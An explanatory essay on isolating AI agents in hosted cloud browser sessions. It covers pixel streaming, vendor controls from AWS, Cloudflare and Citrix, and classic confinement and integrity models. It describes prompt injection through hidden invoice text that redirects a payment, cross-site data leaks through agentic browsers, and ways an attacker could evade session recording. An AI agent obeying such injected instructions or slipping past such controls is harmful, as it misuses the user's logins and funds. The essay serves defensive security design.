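# Running AI tools in isolated cloud sessions and streaming only the screen: what the boundary protects and what it leaves exposed

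## What it means to run an AI tool remotely and show only its screen

A company can run an AI tool on a machine in a data centre and send its staff only a picture of that machine's screen. The tool, the files it opens and the webpages it loads stay on the remote machine. In this arrangement, which engineers call pixel streaming, the employee's computer receives a stream of images and sends back mouse movements and keystrokes. Companies have long used it for ordinary web browsing, under the name remote browser isolation, so that code from a webpage never runs on an employee's device. Cloud providers now also sell it for AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model operates a browser or a desktop on someone's behalf.

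Suppose an employee asks an agent to process an invoice on a supplier's web portal. The agent's browser starts on a fresh machine in the cloud. The agent opens the invoice, signs in to the company's accounting system with the employee's login, copies the amount and bank details into a payment form, and stops for approval. The employee watches on a laptop through a live view, a stream that also lets a person take over the mouse. After the employee confirms the payment, the provider deletes the machine. A hosted session is one such run, from the machine's start to its deletion.

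The agent here is a computer-use agent, an AI model that reads a screen and issues clicks and keystrokes. Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents* (2026), which describes cloud desktops for such agents, contrasts them with older office automation scripts, which find a button by a fixed rule and break when the page changes. A computer-use agent uses a screenshot to find where the button has moved.

A trust boundary is a line in a system where someone checks what crosses, because the two sides should not be trusted equally. The invoice case has one between the laptop and the session, where images come out and clicks go in, and another around the session's network connection. The company can restrict egress, the traffic that leaves the session through that connection, with an allowlist of destinations the session may contact. OpenAI advises developers to allow only the sites that a task requires.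 For this task, the list might contain only the accounting system and the supplier's portal.

Now suppose the invoice contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, to send the payment to a different account. The employee sees a blank margin, but software that extracts the document's text will include the instruction, and the model may follow it as if it came from the employee. This is called prompt injection. An attacker places text or images where a model will read them, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes how an invoice with hidden text hijacked a customer's session through a business bank's AI assistant. The researchers attacked their own account, and the bank has since closed the hole. SecurityWeek relays a similar story from the security firm Bowbridge, in which the metadata of a supplier's quote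 contained an instruction aimed at the agent that was comparing prices.

### The risk in a browser and the risk in an agent

A browser is risky even without AI. Nearly every webpage contains scripts, mostly written by strangers, and the browser runs them on the same machine that holds the employee's files, passwords and open connections to company systems. The browser's sandbox limits what these scripts can do to the machine. Its same-origin policy stops them from reading data that belongs to another origin, meaning another combination of scheme (http or https), host name and port. For example, a malicious page in one tab cannot read a bank's page in another.

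Both defences depend on the browser having no serious flaws, and it always has some. In February 2026 Google patched a zero-day in Chrome, a flaw that attackers were exploiting before a fix existed, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Patches First Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026). In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days across all kinds of software in 2025. Browsers accounted for less than a tenth of them, according to a summary by the training organisation SANS. That is only about eight, but a single browser flaw can expose anyone who opens a malicious page before the update arrives.

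A hosted session moves this risk to a remote machine. The page's code still runs and may still break out of the browser, but it then controls only that machine, which the provider will soon delete.

An agent adds a different risk because it acts on what it reads while holding the user's logins. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (Trail of Bits, 2026) points out that an agent inside a browser has the same access to data and credentials as the browser's user. An attacker who can steer the agent doesn't need a flaw in the browser's code. The same-origin policy offers little help, because it restricts scripts but deliberately lets people copy information from one page to another, and an agent can do that copying as automatically as a script.

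Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, traced how an agent can carry data from one site to another. Whatever the agent reads on one site stays in its interaction history, the running record that the model receives at each step, and the agent can later write it into a form on another site. An attacker can cause this by planting an instruction on the second site, but it can also happen without an attacker. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a page that embeds another site's content, and the agent might type the whole summary, including the embedded content, into a text box on the outer page. Wang and colleagues tested five agentic browsers and found frequent leaks both with and without an attack.

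Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), at the University of Washington, examined seven agentic browsers in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. On ChatGPT Atlas, they carried out a complete attack in which one site stole data from another. Three other browsers gave the agent enough access for the same attack if a prompt injection succeeded. They concluded that the same-origin policy in these browsers is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. They ran their tests on a Mac, not in the cloud, but the location probably matters little because the data travels through the agent, between pages it can already read.

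Security engineers have long called a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that it has legitimate authority and someone without that authority gets it to act for them. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) studies an example in which an agent whose task is only to read something ends up granting access to the user's account. The agent in the invoice case has authority to enter payments, and it keeps that authority when its browser moves to the cloud.

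### The remote playground

The idea of running untrusted code elsewhere and showing the user only its interface dates from the 1990s. *Secure Execution of Java Applets using a Remote Playground*, by Malkhi and Reiter, developed it for applets, small programs that were embedded in webpages and ran in the browser. They had published an earlier version with Avi Rubin in 1998. Java already confined applets in a sandbox, but small programming errors had let applets escape more than once, and Malkhi and Reiter expected more such errors. As a second line of defence, they set aside a machine, the playground, to run every applet that entered the organisation.

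Their system put a proxy, a program that relays web traffic, between the browser and the web. When a page contained an applet, the proxy replaced the reference to it with one to the graphics server, a small trusted program already stored on the employee's machine. The proxy then fetched the applet, rewrote its code so that every call to draw something or read input went over the network to the graphics server, and sent the rewritten applet to the playground. In one example from the paper, an applet prints "Click!" wherever the user clicks. The user's browser sends the click to the playground, where the applet computes its response, and the playground sends back the word and the coordinates at which to draw it.

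Malkhi and Reiter's playground sent drawing commands, whereas a modern hosted session often sends finished images. A trusted program on the user's machine therefore had to interpret messages from an untrusted program. They mostly limited those messages to simple values such as integers and strings, which gave an attacker few ways to exploit them, but they could not rule out a flaw in the code that unpacked the messages.

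The rest of the protection came from the network. Malkhi and Reiter recommended that applets run under accounts with few permissions, that file servers refuse requests from the playground, and that employees' machines refuse connections from it except on ports reserved for the graphics server. At the extreme, an organisation could put the playground outside its firewall, where an applet would have no more access than it had on the server it came from.

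Running applets on a remote playground instead of the user's machine protected the user's files from applets that tried to read, alter or delete them. Applets that hogged the processor slowed only the playground. The design also weakened a privacy attack in which an applet sent an email from the user's machine to reveal the user's account name, because applets on the playground ran under a different account. An applet that opened endless windows remained a nuisance, since the windows still appeared on the user's screen. A cap on the number of windows would have contained the problem, but Malkhi and Reiter left that to commercial products.

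A footnote says the paper does not cover data that users voluntarily give to an applet. If an employee typed a password into a hostile applet's window, the playground would receive it like any other input.

That exclusion was fair for applets, since most of them needed nothing of value from the user. It is much harder to accept for an agent, which is useful because the employee gives it an invoice and a login. Malkhi and Reiter state openly that the playground must have no access to anything valuable, so that a hostile program can take it over completely without harming the organisation. The case for the playground depends on that condition, and a session signed in to an accounting system does not meet it.

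Malkhi and Reiter faced a version of this problem with ActiveX controls, another kind of downloadable program. Developers wrote these controls expecting full access to the user's machine, and Malkhi and Reiter predicted that isolation would break more of them than it did applets. For Java programs with a trusted digital signature, they proposed a second playground with access to some protected resources. A company does something similar when it gives an agent's session a login. The analogy is imperfect because a signature identifies who wrote a program, which is a reasonable basis for trust when the program's behaviour is fixed. An agent's behaviour depends on the documents it reads, which in the invoice case were written by a supplier.

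### Where the model runs

The container or virtual machine holds the browser, the files and the tools. The model usually runs outside it, on a separate inference endpoint, even when people describe the setup as "running the AI in a container". This endpoint is a server that often belongs to the company that makes the model.

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for controlling a desktop with its Claude models, says that Claude "doesn't directly connect" to the environment it operates. Instead, a program called the agent loop sends the task to the model, and the model returns a request, such as taking a screenshot or clicking at given coordinates. The loop carries out the request in the container and sends back the result. This repeats until the model returns a written answer. Google's *Computer Use* describes the same cycle for Google's models.

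The model and the browser session keep separate records. OpenAI warns developers that continuing a conversation with the model does not restore the browser session or its logins. At AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the two also need separate permissions. The setup instructions in *Interact with web applications using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser* list the right to run a browser session separately from the right to call a model. The agent's commands and the person's live view also reach the session through different endpoints. Some products, such as OpenAI's *Agents API*, let a customer have one provider host both the model and the sandbox, so the customer has to trust one provider instead of two.

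Isolating the container limits what an agent can do there but doesn't change the model itself. The session's screen goes to the employee's laptop as a stream of images and to the inference endpoint as screenshots, which include the supplier's bank details. An allowlist on the container may not control where the screenshots are sent, because the agent loop can run outside the container. Anthropic's reference implementation runs the loop inside the container, which therefore needs a network route to the model.

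### Three questions about protection

Whether a hosted session is safe depends on what needs protecting and from whom. This raises three questions, and a good answer to one settles little about the others.

Hostile code in a webpage or document can threaten the employee's laptop. Malkhi and Reiter designed the playground to counter this threat, and their reasoning applies here because the code runs on another machine. The laptop is still exposed through its connection to the session. It has to decode whatever stream the session sends, and any file the employee downloads from the session crosses the boundary intact.

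An agent running in a remote session can still follow an injected instruction, or make a mistake, and pay the wrong account under the employee's name. The accounting system receives a valid login and a properly completed form, whichever machine they come from. The company therefore has to limit what the session holds and can reach, and have a person check the important steps. Anthropic recommends a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, an allowlist of domains, and human confirmation of decisions with real consequences. It has also trained its models to resist prompt injection and runs automatic checks on the screenshots, but it says the other precautions remain important. Anthropic also advises keeping login details away from the model, but an agent needs access to the accounting system to enter an invoice. An employee or a separate program can sign in first, which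 hides the password from the model but leaves it in control of the account.

Running an AI tool remotely may send company data to two outside firms, one that hosts the session and one that runs the model. OpenAI tells developers that its software sends page text or screenshots to OpenAI, that switching off storage in a request does not end every form of retention, and that the firm hosting the environment has its own data policy. Data can also remain after a session ends. AWS's *Session management* describes a small virtual machine dedicated to each session, but also a 30-day retention period for session data. Both outside firms may therefore hold copies of the payment record even if the employee's laptop keeps none.

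## How a hosted session is built, from start to deletion

Vendors explain how their hosted sessions work in their customer manuals. These manuals are good evidence of where a control sits and what its designers meant it to cover, but they don't prove that it withstands an attack. AWS documents its browser service for agents, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser, almost step by step, so the invoice case can be traced through that service as an example. Two manuals for isolated browsers meant mainly for people, Cloudflare's *Isolation policies* and Citrix (2025), cover clipboards, files and printing in more detail. Cloudflare runs a global network that carries and filters web traffic, and Citrix sells remote desktops.

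### Signing in and starting the machine

Before the agent can open the invoice, the company's software must request a browser from AWS. AWS offers a ready-made browser configuration, but customers need to define a custom one if they want recordings or fixed browser policies. The software signs its request with the company's AWS credentials, and AWS checks the request against the company's permission rules. Starting a session, sending it commands and watching its live view require separate permissions, so a company can let a program show the session to an employee without letting it send the agent's commands. A session lasts 15 minutes by default and eight hours at most.

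None of this identifies the employee. AWS authenticates the software that makes the request, and the company has to track which session belongs to whom. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* describes this duty for Runtime, a related service that runs the agent's own program. If the company's software mixed up two sessions, an employee could open a live view of a colleague's accounting session. Isolation between the two machines wouldn't prevent this, because the stream would be working as designed. For Runtime, AWS also warns customers about letting the calling software supply the user's name, which AWS doesn't verify. It prefers a signed token from the company's identity provider.

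Citrix can require employees to log in before they use the browser. An administrator can choose to require the employee's normal directory account, a shared passcode of at least ten characters, or no login, which Citrix suggests only for a simple trial. A shared passcode keeps strangers out but doesn't identify which employee is using the browser.

### What an attacker would have to break

AWS then starts a microVM, a small virtual machine dedicated to this session, with its own memory, file system and share of the processor. If a hostile page takes over the browser, the attacker may next try to reach the physical computer underneath, which may be running other customers' sessions. How hard that is depends largely on the kernel, the core of an operating system, which manages memory, files and devices. Other programs reach these through system calls, which are requests to the kernel.

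In a plain container, programs have their own view of the files and the network, but they share the host computer's kernel with everything else on it, so one exploitable kernel bug may be enough to escape. The developers of gVisor, an open-source alternative, describe a program in this position as "only one system call away from host compromise". To exploit the Linux bug Dirty Cow, for example, gVisor's *Security Model* says an attacker's program would open a particular file or make a particular system call, then use several threads to win a race inside the kernel and gain control of memory belonging to the system. Administrators can block the system calls that a program doesn't need, but the filter has to fit the program closely to be of much use, and a browser needs a great many calls.

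gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program on the host and answers the container's system calls with its own code. When a program in the container asks for its process number, for example, the Sentry looks the number up in its own table and makes no call to the host at all. It does need the host for some things, such as timers, but its developers have cut those calls to a short list. Depending on the configuration, it can't open files or create network connections on the host, and a helper process hands it the files it may use. To escape, an attacker would have to exploit the Sentry and then the host's kernel. The two share no code, so a single bug is unlikely to open both.

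A full virtual machine gives the session a complete operating system with its own kernel, which the processor's hardware keeps separate from the host. Control passes to the host only at certain events, which a program called a hypervisor handles. To reach the host, an attacker who controls the session has to find a flaw in the hypervisor or in the code that imitates disks, network cards and other devices. A microVM works the same way but leaves out most of the imitated devices. This gives the attacker less code to search for flaws and lets the machine start quickly enough for a provider to use a new one for every session.

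A plain container is clearly the weakest of these, but the order of the others is less certain. gVisor's developers call virtual machines the gold standard for isolation, but argue that virtualisation hardware alone doesn't make a system safe. The code that imitates a device can be more complex than a system call, and the supporting program on the host often has no sandbox of its own. By that reasoning, a microVM may well be safer than a full virtual machine with many devices attached, depending on what the provider has removed.

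Wiping a microVM's memory protects the next session, but not sessions that share a processor core at the same time. AWS therefore overstates the protection when it says that destroying the microVM and wiping its memory eliminates any risk of data leaking between sessions. gVisor's developers cite L1TF, a processor flaw that lets a program in one virtual machine attack another that is sharing its core. gVisor also offers little protection against such flaws and relies on the host's operator to deal with them.

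The choice of layer also matters less to the accounting department than to AWS, because all four layers separate the session from the host. An attacker who controls the browser can use the accounting login without breaking any of them. On Runtime, any code inside the microVM can also use a local service to fetch the AWS credentials that the company has assigned to the agent. AWS advises customers to give those credentials as few permissions as possible, and it lists preventing prompt injection as one of the customer's responsibilities.

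### Loading the rules and signing in to company applications

The company's rules should be in place before the browser opens a page. AWS accepts Chrome's enterprise policies, which many companies already use to manage staff browsers. A managed policy belongs to a custom browser configuration and applies to every session started from it. A session can also have its own recommended policy, but cannot override the managed one. AWS's sample managed policy turns off autofill and password saving, which is sensible for a browser that an agent will operate.

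AWS reads a policy file only when someone creates the configuration or starts the session. If an administrator later tightens a managed policy in the company's storage, the existing configuration doesn't change, and new sessions still start under the old rules.

Many companies also inspect their encrypted web traffic by routing it through a proxy that decrypts each connection, checks it and encrypts it again with the company's own certificate. A fresh session would reject that certificate, because by default it trusts only publicly recognised authorities. AWS can install the company's root certificate when the session starts, after checking its format and dates. It goes into the operating system's list of trusted authorities, so the browser and other programs in the session accept it. Nobody can change the certificate until the session ends.

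The agent still has to log in to the accounting system. A new browser has no cookies, the small pieces of data that sites store in a browser, including the ones that keep a user logged in. Cloudflare doesn't send the cookies from an employee's local browser to the remote one, so a company that isolates an application may also have to isolate the page where staff sign in to it. According to Cloudflare's product brief *Remote Browser Isolation*, a browser extension can copy cookies between the two browsers so that staff don't have to log in twice. The extension also carries working logins across the boundary, so a company that wants to keep the browsers separate should probably not install it.

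On AgentCore, the employee can log in by hand through the live view. AWS's *Managing Browser Sessions* explains how the company's software can turn off the agent's command connection while the employee types a password, then turn it back on. Logging in by hand for every invoice would defeat much of the purpose of an agent, so AWS also lets the company save a browser profile, which holds the cookies and other data that sites have stored. Once the employee has logged in and the software has saved the profile, later sessions start already logged in until the accounting system's cookies expire.

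A saved profile remains after the machine is deleted and can be as valuable as a password. AWS warns that profiles may contain authentication cookies and tells customers to restrict who can use them. A profile captures whatever the browser has stored at the time of the save, so it makes sense to save it straight after the login, before the agent visits a supplier's portal and adds that site's data.

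### Three ways to deliver the screen

The remote browser can now fetch the accounting page, run its scripts and lay it out. It then has to send some version of the result to the employee's laptop, and vendors differ in what they send. *What Is Remote Browser Isolation and How Does RBI Work*, a guide from Skyhigh Security, which sells such a service, compares the main methods.

With pixel streaming, the service captures the finished screen, compresses it into images or video and sends that to the laptop, which receives none of the page's HTML or scripts. The laptop's security still depends on the viewer program, which comes from the service, and on the decoder that turns the compressed stream back into pictures. Decoders are complicated and have had security flaws. A malicious page can influence the stream only indirectly, because the service's encoder produces it. But an attacker who had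 also taken over the encoder could send the laptop any data.

In DOM reconstruction, the remote browser loads the page and builds its DOM, the structured representation of the page's text, images and controls. The service removes whatever it considers dangerous and sends the rest to the laptop, where the employee's own browser displays it. Text stays sharp and scrolling feels normal. But the laptop still processes HTML, style sheets and fonts from the original site, and some products send filtered scripts as well. The company has to trust the filter to catch every attack and the laptop's whole browser engine to handle anything the filter misses. If a malicious font gets through, the laptop is about as exposed as if the employee had visited the page directly.

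Cloudflare sends drawing commands and calls this method network vector rendering. Chrome draws pages with Skia, a graphics library that turns commands for shapes, text and images into pixels. Cloudflare's *What is browser isolation?* explains that the service intercepts these commands in the remote browser, encrypts them and streams them to the local browser, which does the drawing. Malkhi and Reiter's playground worked on a similar principle. The laptop's security depends on the program that interprets the commands and the local graphics code that carries them out.

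The program on the laptop has to handle both drawing commands and images. Obezuk, in *Introducing Cloudflare Browser Isolation beta*, wrote that the service sends the device only drawing commands, but the canvas, an area of the page that a script fills in directly, was an exception. Many web applications draw on a canvas, including Google Sheets and the online version of Microsoft Word. Cloudflare used to turn the canvas into pixels on its servers and send a new image for every frame. Since April 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Canvas Remoting*, the service has sent the canvas's own drawing commands instead, and the laptop draws them on a hidden surface before adding them to the page. Three-dimensional graphics still travel as images, according to *Browser Isolation*, Cloudflare's log of product changes.

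Cloudflare suggests that its method, which streams drawing commands, can be more secure than both pixel streaming and DOM reconstruction, whereas Skyhigh Security ranks it between the two. Cloudflare has a good case against DOM reconstruction, because drawing commands don't carry the page's HTML or scripts to the laptop. Its case against pixel streaming is weaker. Pixel streaming also keeps the page's code off the laptop, so the comparison depends on whether a video decoder or an interpreter of drawing commands has fewer exploitable flaws. The laptop must check more kinds of instruction in a command stream, but video formats are complicated too. Both rankings are vendors' judgements about design and don't settle which method is more secure. The vendors also disagree about speed and cost, which affect how widely companies use each method.

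Much less data travels in the other direction, from the employee's device to the remote browser. In the typical design Cloudflare described in 2020, the remote browser responds to the employee's input as if it came from its own keyboard and mouse.

### The live view and the agent's connection

AgentCore streams pixels to the person watching the session. According to AWS's *Live View*, each session launches its own server for DCV, Amazon's remote desktop software. Software at the company using AgentCore creates a time-limited web address for the stream and signs it with the company's credentials. A component in the employee's browser opens the connection, decodes the video and draws each frame. Anyone who has the signed address can generally use it until it expires, so the company should treat it like a temporary password.

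The employee can also use the live view to take over from the agent, hand control back, or end the session. In the invoice case, the employee might take over to correct an amount or solve a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to block automated visitors.

The agent's software controls the browser through a separate connection and doesn't need the video. This connection uses the Chrome DevTools Protocol, the interface that web developers use to inspect and debug pages. Through it, the software can read a page's structure and text, click a particular button without being given its position on the screen, fill in a form or take a screenshot. The session therefore has two outputs, which carry different information. For instance, the invoice's hidden instruction is invisible in the video but comes through the DevTools connection as plain text, so even an employee who watches the live view carefully can't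 see everything the model may be reading.

AWS has since added another way for an agent to control the session. The DevTools protocol can't handle print dialogs, right-click menus or some pop-up alerts, so the agent can also send clicks and keystrokes to the operating system and capture the whole desktop. If the agent names a key that the service doesn't recognise, the service reports success but does nothing, and the agent could proceed as if it had closed a warning that is still on the screen. A company that switches off the DevTools connection while an employee types a password should also check that the agent can't capture the desktop through this other route.

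### Clipboard, files and destinations

An employee can't copy text out of a video, so a service that streams pixels needs a separate channel for each function staff expect, such as copying, downloading and printing. Each channel needs a control, and the defaults differ by vendor. Cloudflare allows copying, pasting, uploading, downloading, typing and printing unless an administrator forbids them. Citrix turns off the clipboard, printing and file transfer by default. A company that keeps Cloudflare's default settings will protect its laptops from hostile pages, but it won't restrict what staff copy out of an internal application.

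| Control | Where the restriction applies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Copy and paste | Between the local and remote clipboards. Cloudflare can also limit copying to isolated pages. | An employee can retype or photograph what is on the screen. |
| Download | Between the remote browser and the laptop. Cloudflare can show the file remotely instead. | The file can still reach the remote browser. |
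| Upload | Between the laptop and the remote browser. | A site can still receive files from a cloud storage service, or files the remote browser has already downloaded. |
| Typing | On keyboard input to the remote page. | An employee can click the letters of an on-screen keyboard that the page provides. |
| Printing | In the remote session. Citrix makes a PDF there and sends it to the laptop. | If allowed, printing delivers a copy of the page as a file. |
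| Saved logins | In the company's AWS permissions, which decide who can load a profile. | Once a session has loaded a profile, the agent can act through its logins. |

Cloudflare's manual describes gaps in its upload, download and typing controls. To close the file gaps, it recommends a rule in Cloudflare's web gateway, which inspects traffic between the remote browser and the internet. The gateway can block certain file types wherever the files come from. According to Cloudflare's product brief, it can also scan traffic for sensitive content such as health records or source code.

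In its manual, Cloudflare suggests, for example, isolating ChatGPT and disabling copy, paste and file uploads to stop staff from giving it confidential information. That would stop an employee from pasting in a whole customer list, but not from typing in a few names. Disabling the keyboard would stop the typing too, but would make the chatbot unusable. These controls work best against carelessness and bulk copying. Cloudflare's logs also record who tried a forbidden action, on which site and when, so administrators can learn from the attempts.

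These controls apply to the person at the laptop. An agent that reads a page through the DevTools connection doesn't use that person's clipboard, so a ban on copying doesn't keep the page's text from the model.

The simplest place to put an allowlist, which limits the sites a session can reach, is the browser. Chrome's enterprise policies include lists of permitted and forbidden addresses, and Citrix offers its own list, which allows everything by default. A browser list blocks other sites for an agent that uses the browser as intended. But because the browser enforces the list, it may have no effect if an attacker takes over the browser or runs another program in the session.

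A company can also put the list on its own proxy and have AgentCore send the browser's traffic through it, using an option set when the browser starts. AWS warns that this setting doesn't guarantee that all traffic will go through the proxy, and that it could be changed during the session. AgentCore doesn't check that the proxy works before starting the session, so if the proxy is down, the employee finds out when pages fail to load.

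AWS recommends placing the session in the customer's own virtual private cloud, a section of AWS's network that the customer controls, so that limits on connections don't depend on the browser. The network can then block every program in the session from connecting to anything except the accounting system and the supplier's portal. Citrix documents a similar arrangement for customers who run its browsers in their own Microsoft Azure accounts, where a firewall filters all outgoing web requests. All browsers in a Citrix catalogue, a group of machines with identical settings, share the same firewall rules. An invoice agent that needs only two sites should have its own catalogue, because otherwise it will also have access to the sites that the other browsers need.

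*Kitesurf* describes Cloudflare's browser for AI agents, also called Kitesurf, which applies the same idea internally by dividing each session into separate components. One runs the page's scripts, another turns the page into an image or PDF, and only the third may contact the network. In principle, a malicious script must send its requests through that third component, where the service can check them.

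### Recording the session and deleting it

A custom AgentCore browser can record its sessions and store the recordings in the company's own cloud storage, so the company can check what the agent did if a payment goes wrong. Besides video, the recordings include changes to the page's structure, clicks, scrolling, form entries, error messages, DevTools commands and network requests, according to AWS. An investigator can jump to the moment when the agent filled in the supplier's account number and inspect the page's HTML, including text that the live view didn't show.

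The recording of an invoice session would include the supplier's bank details and might include whatever the employee typed into a login form. So the company should guard its recordings about as closely as its accounting system.

Recordings can also miss activity, because the recorder is a browser extension that works only in the browser context AgentCore provides. A context is a separate set of tabs with its own cookies, and automation software can open a new one with a single command. In a troubleshooting tip, AWS tells developers who want recordings not to open new contexts. But an attacker who could choose the agent's commands might open one to avoid being recorded. Logs from a proxy or firewall outside the session are harder to avoid, but they show only where the traffic went, not what the agent did on each page.

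The session ends when the company's software stops it or when its time runs out. If the software doesn't stop it promptly, a session with a long limit would leave a browser running for hours after the payment, possibly still logged in to the accounting system. Citrix ends sessions that have been idle for a set time. In its example, the employee sees a warning after 15 minutes without activity, and the session ends five minutes later.

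AWS destroys the microVM, while Citrix deletes the browsing history and cached pages. Citrix's machine can apparently stay in service, since the company's updates reach machines in customers' Azure accounts only when they next restart. Both methods clear away what the last user did during ordinary browsing. But if an attacker had altered the operating system beneath the browser, those changes could survive the deletion of browsing data, whereas destroying the machine would remove them.

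After AWS destroys the machine, a saved profile still keeps its cookies, and the recording stays in storage until the company deletes it. If an attacker has copied a login cookie out of the session, the accounting system may continue to accept it until it expires or someone revokes it.

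## What the design lets in and out

Before anyone attacks a hosted session, a company can learn a lot about it by working out who can read each piece of information and who can change something as a result. The basic rules for both date from the 1970s, when people worried about strangers' programs sharing one large computer.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Malkhi and Reiter's playground did not cover data that a user voluntarily gives to an applet. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) had taken up that case 25 years earlier. It imagines a customer who runs a program that somebody else owns, which it calls a service. Operating systems could already stop the service from opening the customer's other files, but not from passing on data it had legitimately received. A tax program, for instance, needs the customer's income and might quietly send the figure to its author. The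 confinement problem is how to prevent such leaks.

Lampson listed several ways a service could leak data. It could write the data to a file in its owner's directory or send a message to another program. It could encode the data in its bill, since the owner gets a copy. It could also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program could read the pattern from changes in the computer's speed. Lampson sorted these into storage channels (such as files that someone else can read later), legitimate channels (such as the bill), and covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information.

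A program that calls no other program can't leak, but it can't do much, because even reading a file means calling the operating system. Lampson therefore proposed a weaker rule, transitivity, under which the customer must also confine any program that a confined program calls and the customer doesn't trust. Under a further rule, masking, the customer determines everything that the service puts into legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer would calculate the bill from the vendor's published specifications, and the service could only accept or refuse the job.

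A system can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but closing covert channels slows it unreasonably, according to Purdue University lecture slides summarising Steven Lipner's 1975 reply to Lampson. To hide timing signals, for example, the system would have to show each program a clock that depends only on that program's own activity, and users would still have their own clocks. Lampson had suggested a less demanding alternative, limiting how much data a covert channel can carry.

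A hosted session meets some of these conditions. Lampson assumed that a confined program keeps no memory between calls, and deleting the machine achieves that unless the company has saved a browser profile. Transitivity is harder to satisfy because every request to the model calls a program on another firm's server, and the company must either confine that program or trust it.

### Biba's integrity rule

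The invoice with the hidden instruction poses the reverse problem, because the harm comes from what the agent reads. Ken Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written at MITRE, a research organisation working for the US Air Force, gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many programs may read it, but very few should be able to change it, because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency. A secrecy label can't express that combination. Biba therefore gave data a separate integrity level, based on how much damage sabotaging it could do, and gave programs a level based on how far the company or agency trusts their users.

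Biba also separated direct sabotage, in which an attacker alters the victim's data, from indirect sabotage, in which the attacker supplies data or code that the victim then uses. The MITRE report compares the first to a knife attack and the second to poisoning someone's food. Prompt injection works in the second way, through text that the attacker supplies and the AI tool reads.

The strictest of Biba's policies blocks both kinds. Young, in *Modeling Integrity*, a lecture at the University of Texas, states it compactly. If i(x) is the integrity level of x, a program s may read an object o only if i(s) ≤ i(o), and may write to it only if i(o) ≤ i(s). In other words, a program reads only what is at least as trustworthy as itself and writes only to what is no more trustworthy. Suppose that s reads an object o₁ and then writes to an object o₂. The two rules together give

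i(o₂) ≤ i(s) ≤ i(o₁).

The same holds however many programs pass the information along, so nothing from a supplier's invoice can reach a record that the company trusts more than the invoice.

This rule would forbid the invoice agent's task. The agent has to write to the accounting system, which requires a high level, and a program at that level may not read a supplier's invoice. Biba described two looser policies. Under the low-water mark policy, the agent could read the invoice, but its level would fall to the invoice's level and it could no longer enter the payment. The MITRE report acknowledges that a program can lose the access it needs for its work this way, and that restarting it is the only remedy. Under the ring policy, a program may read anything but may write only at or below its own level. The program has to check that what it reads is sound, and Biba expected someone to verify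 that its code does this.

An agent with a login works under something close to the ring policy, since it reads any page it visits and writes wherever its account allows. But the kind of verification Biba relied on suits short programs with fixed behaviour, and nobody can yet prove that a language model will always ignore instructions in the invoices it reads.

### Three ways to put a session between staff and a model

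What each party can read and change depends on how the company sets up the session. In one arrangement, employees use an outside chatbot through an isolated browser. In another, an agent operates a hosted browser while an employee watches, as in the invoice case. In a third, the company runs one of its own applications on its own machine, sends the model screenshots, and turns the model's replies into clicks. The table assumes that the services stream pixels and that their software has no exploitable flaw.

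| Party | Outside chatbot in an isolated browser | Agent in a hosted browser | Company's own application, sent as screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's laptop | Can read the picture of the chatbot. Can change what goes in, by typing, pasting or uploading. | Can read the live view. Can change anything the session can reach, if the employee takes over. | Needs no connection, unless the company gives the employee a live view. |
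| Model | Can read prompts and uploaded files. Can change only its own reply, unless staff have connected it to other services. | Can read page text, screenshots and the files it opens. Can change whatever the session's logins permit. | Can read what the application displays. Can change whatever the screen offers to that account. |
| Company application | Can read nothing from the chatbot. Changes only if an employee enters the chatbot's answer. | Can read the agent's form entries. Can change its own records and what the agent sees next. | Can read clicks and keystrokes. Can change its own records and the next screenshot. |
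| Provider | The isolation provider and the chatbot's owner can each read the conversation, and could alter it. | The session host can read the browser's memory, including cookies. The inference host can read screenshots and could alter the model's actions. | Only the inference host is involved. It can read screenshots and could alter the model's actions. |

When an employee uses a chatbot through an isolated browser, both the chatbot's owner and the isolation provider can read the prompts. The provider's machine has to decrypt the chatbot's page to draw it, so it handles everything the employee types. The arrangement also gives the company a place to log use and restrict uploads. It protects the integrity of company systems better than the confidentiality of prompts, because the chatbot has no login to the accounting system and a manipulated answer has no effect there until an employee acts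 on it. That protection weakens once staff connect the chatbot to their email or files, because it then becomes an agent with logins.

Sending screenshots of the company's own application gives the model the least access, with no file system, network connection or hidden page text. The company's software can crop each screenshot to the part the task needs and refuse clicks outside it. However, the accounting screen probably also shows text that suppliers wrote, such as a payment reference or the invoice itself. The MITRE report points out that a control has to be as fine-grained as the policy it enforces. A mechanism that can only open or close a whole file can't enforce a policy that protects parts of it. A screenshot has the same defect, because the company's labels and the supplier's words arrive in one image, and the model receives all of it or none.

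### The invoice case, flow by flow

The invoice case uses the middle arrangement, an agent in a hosted browser, and involves six flows of information. A flow is blocked if the design has no path for it, filtered if a control limits or alters what passes, and open if the content passes unchanged.

Code from the supplier's portal to the laptop is blocked, because the service streams pixels. With DOM reconstruction it would only be filtered.

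The invoice file takes two steps. The first, from the portal to the session's disk, is open because the agent needs the file. At the second, from the session's disk to the laptop's, the download control filters the file, or blocks it if the company has switched downloads off. If the PDF contains an exploit aimed at PDF readers, the exploit may still work in the session even if the control keeps the file off the laptop, and the session may be logged in to the accounting system at the time.

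The flow of page text to the model is open, and it carries the white-on-white instruction. Software could filter this flow by removing invisible text. But an attacker can also write the instruction in visible text, as a note about changed bank details, and many genuine invoices contain such notes. A filter can't reliably tell a fake note from a genuine one by the wording alone, because the difference is whether the supplier really changed banks.

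The design also lets screenshots out to the inference endpoint. Each one shows whatever is on the screen, which may include the company's balance or other suppliers' invoices along with the one the agent is working on. The company can reduce this exposure by giving the agent an account with access to only a few records, or by blacking out parts of the image before sending it. It can't black out the amount and the account number, because the agent has to copy them.

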